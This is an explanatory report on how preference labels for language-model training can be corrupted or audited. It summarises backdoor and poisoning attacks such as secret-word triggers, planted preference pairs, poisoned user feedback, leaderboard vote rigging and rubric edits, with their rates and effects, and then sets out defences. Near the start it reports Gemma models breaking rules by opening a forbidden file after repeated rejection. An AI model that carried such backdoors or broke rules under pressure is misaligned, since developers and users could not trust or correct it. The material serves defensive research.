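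The last test checks whether training has changed more than a model's tone. Jhaveri and colleagues trained versions of Gemma to reduce its frustration, for example on 6,000 of its own correct maths solutions and 1,500 episodes of finding and fixing an error. They then had each version continue the same conversations, which the original model had written. When the training solutions had a neutral tone, rule-breaking after seven rejections fell from 65% to 48%, and the probes detected less frustration and desperation. The researchers counted this as passing the test. But rule-breaking fell about as much after neutral conversations, so the training may have just made the model more obedient. Only two other kinds of training reduced the extra rule-breaking that rejection caused, and both made Gemma worse at correcting errors.

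For predicting behaviour, this is a good reply to Xiao and colleagues, because whether a model opened a forbidden file doesn't depend on any welfare score. It doesn't answer the objection about welfare itself. The researchers used a few thousand training examples to change the probe readings, tone and behaviour together, which by their definition is a real change in functional welfare. A developer who did the same would get the same readings whether the training had relieved some kind of distress or there had never been any.

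## Manipulated training labels and provenance checks

The people who supply the labels can shape the evidence behind a score, by accident or on purpose, just as developers can. Any faults they introduce will also appear in a held-out split of the same data.

The table lists four ways labels go wrong, apart from honest disagreement between people with different standards.

| Problem | Who can cause it | Access needed | Effect on the proxy |
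|---|---|---|---|
| Careless labels | Any annotator | Ordinary labelling work | Smaller score gaps, or a preference for whatever is quickest to spot |
| Hidden AI labels | An annotator or labelling company | A chatbot in another window | An AI model's standard replaces people's |
| Strategic votes | Any user, perhaps with many accounts | A public website or app | Higher scores for a chosen product or claim |
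| Planted preference pairs | A dishonest annotator, a dataset contributor or someone who can edit stored data | Control over some training pairs | High scores for chosen content, often with normal accuracy elsewhere |

### Careless labels and hidden AI labels

Suppose 88% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, which corresponds to a score gap of 2. If each annotator presses the wrong button 10% of the time, A's share of the labels falls to 80% and the learned gap shrinks to 1.4. A still scores higher, so random mistakes do limited harm. But a tired annotator who picks the longer answer without reading either one teaches the model to prefer longer answers.

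Some annotators may paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its choice. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33 to 46% of the crowd workers they hired to summarise research abstracts had used a language model. The share may be quite different for preference labels, because they take only a click instead of a written summary.

A developer who unknowingly buys AI-generated labels gets a proxy for an AI model's preferences rather than people's. An LLM judge may not reveal the problem, because it may share those preferences.

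### Planted preference pairs

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied a dishonest annotator who writes prompts and chooses between two model responses, but can't write the responses. The annotator adds a secret word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful response as better. The annotator wants the trained chatbot to behave safely until somebody uses the word.

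Researchers simulated an annotator who poisons training data by altering part of Anthropic's harmlessness data. When the annotator supplied 0.5% of the labels, the reward model's accuracy on prompts containing the annotator's secret word fell from 75% to 44%. With 4%, it fell to about 30%. Accuracy on ordinary prompts held up even when 10% of the data was poisoned.

Getting the behaviour into the chatbot itself was harder. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, the attacker had to manipulate about 5% of the labels, and the attack worked only if the developer reused the attacker's prompts during reinforcement learning. A smaller share was enough when training ran for longer or the attack covered only one harmful topic. Most of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data came from 28 annotators, who supplied at least 1.8% each on average. One of them could therefore have supplied 0.5%,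 but reaching 5% would have taken nearly all the labels from about three of them.

An attacker who can add complete pairs to a public dataset has more control, because the attacker also writes the responses. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) planted responses that praised or criticised a target such as Coca-Cola or refugees. In 22% of comparisons on Anthropic's helpfulness data, a reward model trained without planted pairs preferred such responses to the ones people had chosen. Adding 2,000 planted pairs, or 4.6% of the dataset, raised that rate to 88%. On a dataset built from Reddit votes, adding 3,500 planted pairs (1%) raised the rate from 65% to 90%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72% and 73% respectively.

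Here the planted preference transferred easily to the chatbot. In most of the experiments, one round of training on best-of-32 responses at least doubled how often the chatbot produced the targeted content. The chatbot was also trained directly on some of the planted responses. This probably helped, because the attack was weaker when the chatbot and the reward model were trained on separate data.

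*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies attacks on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) by someone who can only flip labels in an existing dataset. The attacker could be an employee with access to stored files. According to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), a small set of well-chosen flips can steer training towards a target policy, whereas a 2025 proof shows that an attacker who injects new pairs may need many of them.

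Developers can avoid all these attacks by training without preference labels. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that outsiders have no labels to poison when a fixed rule scores the answers, as it can for many maths problems. But no such rule exists for most questions about value or welfare.

### Feedback from ordinary users

A chatbot's users can choose prompts and press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but the model writes every response. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether prompts and feedback are enough to plant a false claim. A simulated attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes states the claim, then gives positive feedback when it does.

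The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model directly on 2,000 pieces of feedback, 10% of them supplied by the attacker. On multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the share of answers in which the model chose the false claim rose from 5% to 51% or 65%, depending on the attacker's prompts. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

The attack was much less effective when the model answered in its own words. With the same amount of poisoned feedback, it returned to its original answers about the animal and about fake financial news. Even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of the 10,000 examples, only 16% of the model's answers contained the false claim. The exception was computer code, where 60% of answers contained a planted security flaw. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a tendency a model already has than to overwrite what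 it has learned.

They also repeated the attack with direct preference optimisation. They call the effects comparable but report figures of only 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open answers, so the training method seems to matter a lot.

Adding honest feedback may not weaken the attack much. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 honest ones, the model chose the fake financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% before training. This may be consistent with the 2025 proof, since planting one claim may take far fewer examples than redirecting a whole policy. Hillel and colleagues used small open models and note that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't test.

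User feedback can be misleading even when nobody manipulates it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chatbot system in commercial use, reports that users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the useful clarifying question that came before it. Models trained on this feedback therefore favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was exchanging pleasantries. The developers stopped using these signals as a direct target for reinforcement learning and kept them as one of several scores for ranking candidate responses.

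### Rigged leaderboards

Chatbot Arena's public leaderboard is a simple learned proxy. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to visitors' votes and gives each chatbot one score. Developers can also train on the votes the site publishes.

Because the model fits all the scores together, a vote can help a chatbot that wasn't in the comparison. Suppose A beats C in 600 of 1,000 votes, B beats C in 650 of 1,000, and A and B are never compared. B ranks first. If an attacker adds 84 votes for C against B, B's win rate falls just below 60% and A takes the lead without any new votes on A.

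Arena hides the chatbots' names until people vote, so an attacker must first work out which model wrote each response. Huang, Nasr and colleagues did this with over 95% accuracy for most models in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). In a simulation based on real votes, an attacker needed about 3,100 votes to move the fifth-ranked model to first place, and had to submit about 206,000 prompts because the model rarely came up.

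Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, voted strategically on every pair, including pairs without the model they wanted to promote. With 20,000 votes and known model identities, this raised the target model by about ten places on average, compared with four when they manipulated only votes on pairs that included it.

Some manipulation doesn't require false votes. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, added up to 10,000 votes to a public set of about 100,000. Strategic voting raised models by up to 20 places out of 55. Choosing prompts that suited a model and voting honestly on them raised models by up to 15 places. Prompts in Hungarian took one version of Reka Core from 33rd to 18th. An attacker who also submitted ten copies of a well-chosen rival model could raise a model by up to 45 places, though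 only nine models moved more than ten.

These are all simulations, and in January 2025 Arena's operators said they knew of no real attempts. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes needed to rig a leaderboard grows roughly in proportion to its size. Arena's main text leaderboard has over 5 million votes, so it is much harder to rig than Arena's smaller leaderboards for code and search.

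Leaderboards can require people to log in, limit votes per account and look for unusual voting patterns. But attackers can hide by voting the way the public ranking predicts whenever their target isn't involved. Min and colleagues tried discarding any vote against a model with more than a 70% chance of winning. This cut the gain from strategic voting to six or seven places, but it would also discard honest votes for the model expected to lose. Filtering votes doesn't correct for a skewed mix of prompts. Fleisig and colleagues suggest addressing that by giving each language or topic equal weight.

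### Keeping a record for each label

To investigate a suspicious label, a developer needs to know where it came from. A useful provenance record contains:

- a code for the annotator, so staff can find that person's other labels
- the time of the label and how long it took
- the interface, including which answer appeared first
- the version of the annotation guidelines
- the source of each response, such as a model version or a human writer
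- any later edits, with who made them and why.

Recording the source of each response would be especially useful against pairs like those in *Best-of-Venom*. If a record lists a model as the source, staff can look for the response in that model's logs.

Someone who can edit the labels may be able to edit the records too, so developers can use a hash chain to make changes visible. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the code. Each new record includes the hash of the record before it, so altering an old label breaks the chain from that point unless the attacker recomputes every later hash. If an outside organisation regularly receives a copy of the latest hash, comparing the chain with those copies will reveal the recomputed hashes too.

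This protects against somebody who flips labels in storage. It does nothing about a label that was dishonest when the annotator made it.

### Check items, repeat labels and agreement

Many labelling projects mix in hidden check items, for which staff already know the right answer. Suppose an annotator flips 10% of labels at random but is otherwise always right. The chance of passing 30 check items without a mistake is

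0.9^30 = 0.042, or about 4%.

An annotator who flips the labels on only one kind of item will always pass if the checks include no items of that kind. Rando and Tramèr's attacker flips labels only on items that contain a secret word, and staff can't write check items containing a word they don't know.

Requiring a perfect score also fails many honest annotators. Someone who accidentally mislabels 5% of items has only a 21% chance of getting all 30 right. Allowing three mistakes raises this to 94%, but then the annotator who flips 10% of labels at random passes 65% of the time. Reliably distinguishing the two takes many more check items.

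Repeat labelling checks real items instead of specially prepared ones. Suppose honest annotators agree with each other on 70% of pairs, and an attacker hides 200 flipped labels among 1,800 honest ones. A second, honest annotator who relabels a random 200 of these 2,000 pairs should disagree with about 68 of the attacker's labels. The expected number would be 60 if the first annotator were honest, and about one honest annotator in eight would reach 68 by chance. Relabelling a sample can therefore suggest where to look, but it can't prove that anyone manipulated the labels.

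In Anthropic's data, the same annotator wrote the prompt and ranked the responses. Rando and Tramèr point out that giving these jobs to different people would make the process more robust, because an attacker could then add the secret word to a prompt but couldn't choose the label.

Developers often summarise repeat labels with Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

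Hidden AI labels can raise the agreement rate among annotators. Suppose honest annotators agree with each other on 70% of pairs, which gives κ = 0.4 when the two options are equally common. Suppose also that 40% of all annotators secretly use the same chatbot, which always gives the same verdict on a given pair and agrees with honest annotators on 65% of pairs. Average agreement then rises to 72%. Each chatbot user agrees with other annotators 79% of the time, but each honest annotator does so only 68% of the time. A manager who dismissed the annotators with the lowest agreement would therefore dismiss honest ones.

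### Influence estimates and leaving out a source

Another approach is to ask how much the finished proxy depends on particular labels. For a Bradley–Terry model, removing one vote changes the scores by approximately

H⁻¹g,

where g is the slope of that vote's penalty and H is the curvature of the total penalty, which measures how firmly all the votes together hold the scores in place. The size of g depends on 1 − p, where p is the probability that the fitted scores gave to the vote. A vote with a predicted probability of 5% therefore pulls 19 times as hard as one with a predicted probability of 95%.

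*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) uses an approximation to find the most influential votes, then refits the scores without them to confirm the effect. Removing two votes from a set of 57,477 changed the top model on Chatbot Arena. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that both votes were surprising losses for the leader, against models ranked 43rd and 45th. The new leader was another version of GPT-4, so the switch wouldn't have mattered much to most users. On MT-bench, which has 80 carefully written questions and expert annotators, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

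An influential label may be honest, and a large group of planted labels can do harm even if each has little influence. Developers can test for group effects by removing every label from one source, such as an annotator, a labelling company, a website or a week's work, then retraining the proxy and seeing what changes. This is a swap test on the data. Since removing any labels changes the scores a little, developers should also retrain with the same number removed at random for comparison.

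Fleisig and colleagues similarly removed each company's or family's models, along with all their votes, from the leaderboard data. This moved some of the remaining models by one to four places. Removing random votes accounted for only part of the movement.

Developers can leave out a set of labels, retrain the reward model, and check how often it agrees with them. This is a better test than comparing scores on ordinary prompts, which could miss a secret word. Rando and Tramèr found that clean reward models ignored the secret word, and their clean 7-billion-parameter model was right about 73% of the time. A clean model should therefore agree with only about 27% of the labels the attacker flipped.

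The figures in *Best-of-Venom* also suggest that this test would work, although Baumgärtner and colleagues found it hard to detect planted pairs from their text. On average across the mix of planted pairs, clean reward models would agree with about 52% of the planted labels in Anthropic's data and 61% in the Reddit data. They agreed with 72% and 73% of the ordinary labels, respectively. With thousands of planted pairs, these gaps are too large to be chance.

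However, the test works only if the records group the planted pairs together. An attacker could spread them over many accounts or mix them with honest labels. If an attacker flipped only 200 of an annotator's 2,000 labels using Rando and Tramèr's method, agreement would fall from 73% to about 68%, which might look like unusual but sincere taste. Retraining is also expensive, so developers may prefer to test companies and batches first, then individuals within the suspicious ones.

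### What a genuine record can't prove

A genuine record proves where a label came from, but not that the person meant it. In Hillel and colleagues' attack, a real user gives real feedback on a response that the company's own model wrote, so every field in the record would be correct. The record would also be correct if a paid annotator copied a chatbot's verdict, because it shows which account submitted the label but not how the annotator chose it.

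With strategic prompts, even the votes are sincere, but one person has chosen an unrepresentative set of questions. Developers can detect this only by looking at many records together.

Provenance records are still useful once another check has found a problem. If each label carries an annotator code, a developer that discovers an annotator used a chatbot can remove all that person's labels and retrain. Without the codes, it would have to keep the bad labels or throw away the whole dataset.

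### Documentation, law and privacy

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known standard for describing a dataset. The makers report how they collected the data, who did the work, how they paid those workers and whether they kept the original version, so that other people can decide whether the dataset suits their purpose. But a datasheet describes the dataset as a whole, so it isn't enough to exclude one annotator's labels. That requires a code on every label that identifies the annotator, as in PRISM.

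Laws on training data mostly cover whole datasets. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the type and provenance of their training data, with some exemptions for open models, and to publish a summary of the content they used. Its rules for high-risk systems, which include some that decide who gets public benefits, cover the origin of data and how developers annotated and labelled it. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to publish a summary of their training data, including the types of labels. Neither law clearly requires a record for each preference label, and it is uncertain how much they cover a reward model that a company uses only in its own training.

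Detailed records can reduce annotators' privacy. Someone's choices between answers about abortion or religion can reveal their beliefs, and timing data lets an employer monitor their work minute by minute. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, labels that a company can link to a person generally count as personal data, even if a code replaces the name. The company should collect only the data it needs, delete the records once it no longer needs them, and in some cases erase them on request.

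Erasing personal details seems to conflict with using a hash chain, which is meant to expose deletions. A company can reduce the conflict by keeping the details outside the chain and storing in it only a hash of the details combined with a random number. If the company deletes both the details and the number, the chain stays intact and the remaining hash reveals practically nothing.

The company can also keep the list that links codes to names separately and give only a few staff access to it. Destroying that list after payment protects annotators, and the codes still let developers leave out one person's labels. But the company could then no longer contact annotators about a suspicious pattern or notice when someone it had dismissed came back under another code.

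Tracking users can also change the labels. Huang and colleagues warn that people may use Chatbot Arena differently once they have to log in. Someone who would ask about an illness or a failing marriage anonymously may not do so under their own name. The remaining votes would be harder to fake, but developers would learn less from them about the questions people ask in private.

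## Annotation guidelines as a source of shift and a safeguard

A record of who chose each label is of limited use unless it also includes the question that person was answering. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they can stop taking an antidepressant. One answer says yes, and another says to see a doctor first. Annotators told to choose the answer they would rather receive may pick the first, while those told to choose the answer that would leave the user better off may pick the second. Two companies could each use one of these instructions and both call the results "helpfulness" labels. Such differences may explain part of the drop in accuracy between helpfulness datasets described earlier.

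### Asking for opinions or setting a standard

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of guideline. Descriptive guidelines ask annotators for their own views, which a researcher studying attitudes to hate speech needs. Prescriptive guidelines set one standard that annotators apply whether or not they agree with it, as a social media company needs when it enforces a content policy. Röttger and colleagues argue that most datasets fall between the two and serve neither purpose well.

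They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and gave each group the same 200 Twitter posts to label as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

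Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two annotators. It is low in the first two groups because one label was much more common than the other, so annotators would have agreed by chance on about two-thirds of posts.

The short definition made no clear difference. Annotators who received it apparently fell back on their own views, so a developer can't assume that a sentence or two of instructions will give annotators a common standard. The detailed guidelines did produce a common standard, but high agreement doesn't show that the standard is a good one, since annotators would also agree almost perfectly if they were given a rule that every post with a swear word is hateful.

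### Changing only the layout

Labels can shift even when the definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues randomly assigned 917 annotators to five versions of a labeling task. All five used the same 3,000 tweets, definitions and examples, and each tweet got three labels per version. The table shows the percentage of labels that marked a tweet as offensive or as hate speech.

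| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6 | 26.8 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8 | 29.6 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5 | 28.2 |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4 | 33.5 |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0 | 31.8 |

The single screen, which Kern and colleagues suspect is the most common layout in practice, produced the fewest positive labels of both kinds. When annotators went through all their tweets twice, they found less of whatever they looked for second, perhaps because they were tired.

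Kern and colleagues then trained language models on each version's labels and tested them on all five. The models did no better on labels from their own version than on the others, so a train-by-test matrix alone would have given little sign of a problem. But the models' predictions differed. For offensive language, agreement between the single-screen model and the other four was 0.68 to 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, compared with 0.86 to 0.90 among the other four.

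An extra step before or during labelling can have a similar effect. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compared 60 people who went through a step meant to draw on their lived experience with 44 who didn't. The first group rated the same 30 items as more harmful on average (3.12 against 2.78). They also disagreed more, with entropy, a measure of how widely the ratings are spread, at 2.05 bits against 1.88. Part of the difference in entropy may come from the group sizes, because small samples tend to underestimate entropy.

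AI labellers are sensitive to layout too. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven language models. They kept the definitions fixed but varied whether the model gave both labels together, which label came first, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. The median kappa was 0.91 when they repeated the same design and 0.76 when they changed it. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5 to 53.0%, depending on the model and design.

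People's reactions to a layout didn't predict the models' reactions. Asking people about hate speech and offensive language together lowered the share of tweets they called offensive by 6.0 percentage points, but asking the models about both, with offensive language first, raised the models' share by 2.7 points. Showing six tweets at a time increased hate speech labels for three models and reduced them for four. Reiter and colleagues therefore recommend comparing at least two reasonable designs on the model that will do the labelling. They didn't train proxies on the labels, so we don't know how much of this variation a trained proxy would inherit.

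### A guideline swap on 100 items

A guideline swap measures both effects. Developers randomly assign annotators to one of two versions of the guidelines and have both groups label the same items. They then compare the two sets of labels, train a proxy on each set, and compare the proxies' outputs on held-out items.

Suppose version A of the guidelines says to mark a medical answer as helpful if it would satisfy the user. Version B also requires the answer to say when to see a doctor. Proxy A is trained on labels from version A, and proxy B on labels from version B. The following results for 100 held-out answers are invented.

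| Human labels | Answers | Proxy A says helpful | Proxy B says helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful under both versions | 50 | 47 | 46 |
| Helpful under A only | 22 | 19 | 8 |
| Helpful under B only | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Helpful under neither | 22 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 72 | 61 |

The labels differ on 28 answers. Some of these differences are ordinary disagreement between annotators, so the developers should also have a second group label the answers under version A. If the two version A groups differ on 12 answers, the new wording accounts for roughly 16 of the 28. The changes also split 22 to 6 by direction, and a split at least that uneven would occur only about 0.4% of the time if the wording had no effect.

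Proxy A matches 88% of the labels under version A but only 70% under version B, while Proxy B matches 83% under version B. A developer who compared only the 88% and the 83% might choose version A, but its higher score may just mean that its standard is easier to learn. Choosing between the versions means deciding whether answers like the 22 that are helpful only under A, most of which presumably don't mention a doctor, should count as helpful.

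Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, ran a real swap of this kind. They wrote simple rules for office clothing, school meals, pets in flats and online comments, each banning three features. One group of labellers judged only whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. Another group saw the rule and judged whether the item broke it. For each rule, 20 people in each group labelled each of 2,000 items.

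People were less likely to find a violation when they judged the rule directly than when they answered questions about individual features. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. This is partly because a "yes" to any of three feature questions counted as a violation, which gave three chances for a mistaken "yes". But people who saw the rule were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features. Telling those who hadn't seen the rule about the setting, such as an office or school, didn't remove the difference.

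For all four rules, models trained on the feature labels found more violations than human judges did. So a company that asks annotators whether a comment is insulting, then uses the answers to punish users for insults, may punish more people than its annotators would if they knew the purpose.

### How written rules expose bad labels

Detailed guidelines also make dishonest labels easier to spot. Suppose an annotator wants to promote a brand of running shoe. If annotators are asked only which answer is better, always choosing the one that names the brand may look like personal taste. But if they are asked whether the answer recommends a product the user didn't ask about, and the guidelines include worked cases, anyone can check the label.

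Requiring annotators to give a reason helps with less obvious cases. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually don't record which guideline they relied on, and proposes that they report it for every item. When two annotators disagree, an adjudicator can then see whether they read the same rule differently or used different rules. If adjudicators keep overturning one person's labels under the same rule, staff can check how that person applies it. Staff also need the version number of the guidelines, because a label that breaks version 4 may have been correct under version 3.

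Röttger and colleagues' agreement figures suggest how much this could help. Suppose an annotator flips 10% of labels at random, and an honest colleague relabels 200 items.

| Guidelines | Expected disagreements, honest annotator | Expected disagreements, dishonest annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion (73.9% agreement) | 52 | 62 |
| Detailed rules (93.7% agreement) | 13 | 30 |

Under the opinion question, about one honest annotator in 15 would reach 62 disagreements by chance, but under detailed rules, fewer than one in 10,000 would reach 30. A careful attacker could still avoid detection by flipping only the labels the rules don't settle.

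### Sparrow's 23 rules

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes how DeepMind used narrow questions to train the chatbot Sparrow. DeepMind wrote 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", that annotators could understand separately. An annotator received one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and then judged whether Sparrow had. A reward model learned to predict these judgements from the conversation and the text of the rule.

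Glaese and colleagues tested whether specific rules were better than a general one by having annotators judge the same conversations both ways. The annotators agreed more on whether the chatbot had broken any specific harm rule (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53) than on whether it had said anything harmful (0.37). The reward model given the rules also detected violations better than a general safety classifier, with a ROC-AUC of 0.85 against 0.77. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, because the two models were also trained differently.

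Specific rules don't cover every harm. When annotators tried to draw out harm of any kind, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained harms outside the rules, so a general question about harm is a useful addition. Annotators who judge one conversation at a time also can't see a pattern across many, such as a chatbot that rarely mentions women when users ask about notable scientists.

Sparrow also learned from a second reward model, trained on annotators' choices of the best response. Many of these annotators had never worked with the rules, and Glaese and colleagues suggest that they may have unknowingly chosen responses that broke them. The two sets of instructions could therefore train the chatbot toward conflicting behavior.

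### Instructions for AI labellers

For an LLM judge, the guidelines are the rubric in its prompt. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang and colleagues distinguish between criteria that contain the knowledge needed for grading and criteria that rely on the judge to supply it. A judge can easily check whether an answer includes the point that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding. If the criterion only requires a scientifically accurate explanation, the judge has to supply the science itself. Putting the knowledge in the rubric makes grading easier, but if the rubric is wrong, every judge that follows it will make the same mistake.

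Broad principles are harder to apply. Some developers publish model specifications, which set out how their models should behave, and AI labellers can use these as instructions. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three leading models judge whether responses complied with OpenAI's specification. The models agreed only moderately, partly because they interpreted its wording differently. In other cases, very different responses all passed, so the specification gave little guidance on which was best. Both results can help OpenAI find the passages that need a clearer definition or an example.

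Small changes to a rubric can also have effects that the usual checks miss. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) searched for edits that kept a judge accurate on a benchmark while making it less accurate on another dataset. In the worst case, accuracy on the benchmark rose from 68.6% to 70.6%, while accuracy on a second set of harmlessness comparisons fell from 82.6% to 54.7%. The largest drop for helpfulness was from 61.9% to 52.4%. Reading the rubrics didn't reveal the problem, as both people and language models tended to prefer the edited versions to the original in blind comparisons.

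The edited rubrics also harmed chatbots trained on the judge's labels. On the second datasets, these chatbots won only 40 to 42% of comparisons with those trained using the original. They also lost more often than they won on benchmark prompts, even though the judge's accuracy there had held up. In one case, a chatbot trained with a rubric that favoured brevity gave one-word answers where a short explanation would have been better.

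Accidental changes seem less dangerous than deliberate ones. When Ding and colleagues edited the rubric only to improve its benchmark score, accuracy on the other datasets changed by between −4.7 and +2.4 percentage points. Defences against deliberate edits were weak. A majority vote of three judges recovered at most 3.7 points, and requiring good results on a second benchmark helped in three of four cases but not in the worst one. Running a guideline swap on the data the judge will label would be a more direct check, though it requires trusted labels for at least a sample.

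### Who writes the rules?

Strict guidelines can hide real disagreement. Someone who saw only the high agreement among annotators under Röttger and colleagues' detailed rules might conclude that hate speech is uncontroversial. Strict guidelines also give their writers more control over the labels, and Röttger and colleagues warn that minorities' views may be ignored if minorities have no part in the process.

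Vague guidelines don't avoid this problem, because somebody still has to decide what counts as a good answer. The short definition in Röttger and colleagues' experiment left that decision to whichever 20 people happened to be in the group. Detailed rules still leave annotators some discretion. *Mind the Gap* (2026), citing Buyl and colleagues (2025), notes that when principles conflict or leave something open, the outcome depends on annotators and training algorithms.

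Written rules at least give outsiders something specific to challenge, if developers publish them. Developers should publish every version, with the date and reason for each change. Ding and colleagues' results suggest that publishing the text isn't enough, since readers liked the harmful rubrics. Developers should therefore also publish how each change affects the labels on a fixed set of items, as in the 100-item table. But people who want to get around the rules can also study what is published.

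Developers can record dissent separately from training labels by asking one random group of annotators whether a post breaks the rule and another whether they personally find it hateful. Asking each annotator both questions would be simpler, but the layout experiments suggest that one question may affect the answer to the other. Suppose 19 of 20 annotators in the first group say that a post doesn't break the rule, while 8 of 20 in the second find it hateful. The proxy can learn from the first group's labels, and the developer can publish the second group's answers alongside the rule. Asking the second group about only a random sample of posts would keep the extra cost down. The developer may still keep the rule, but the 95% agreement in the first group would not be evidence that people support it.
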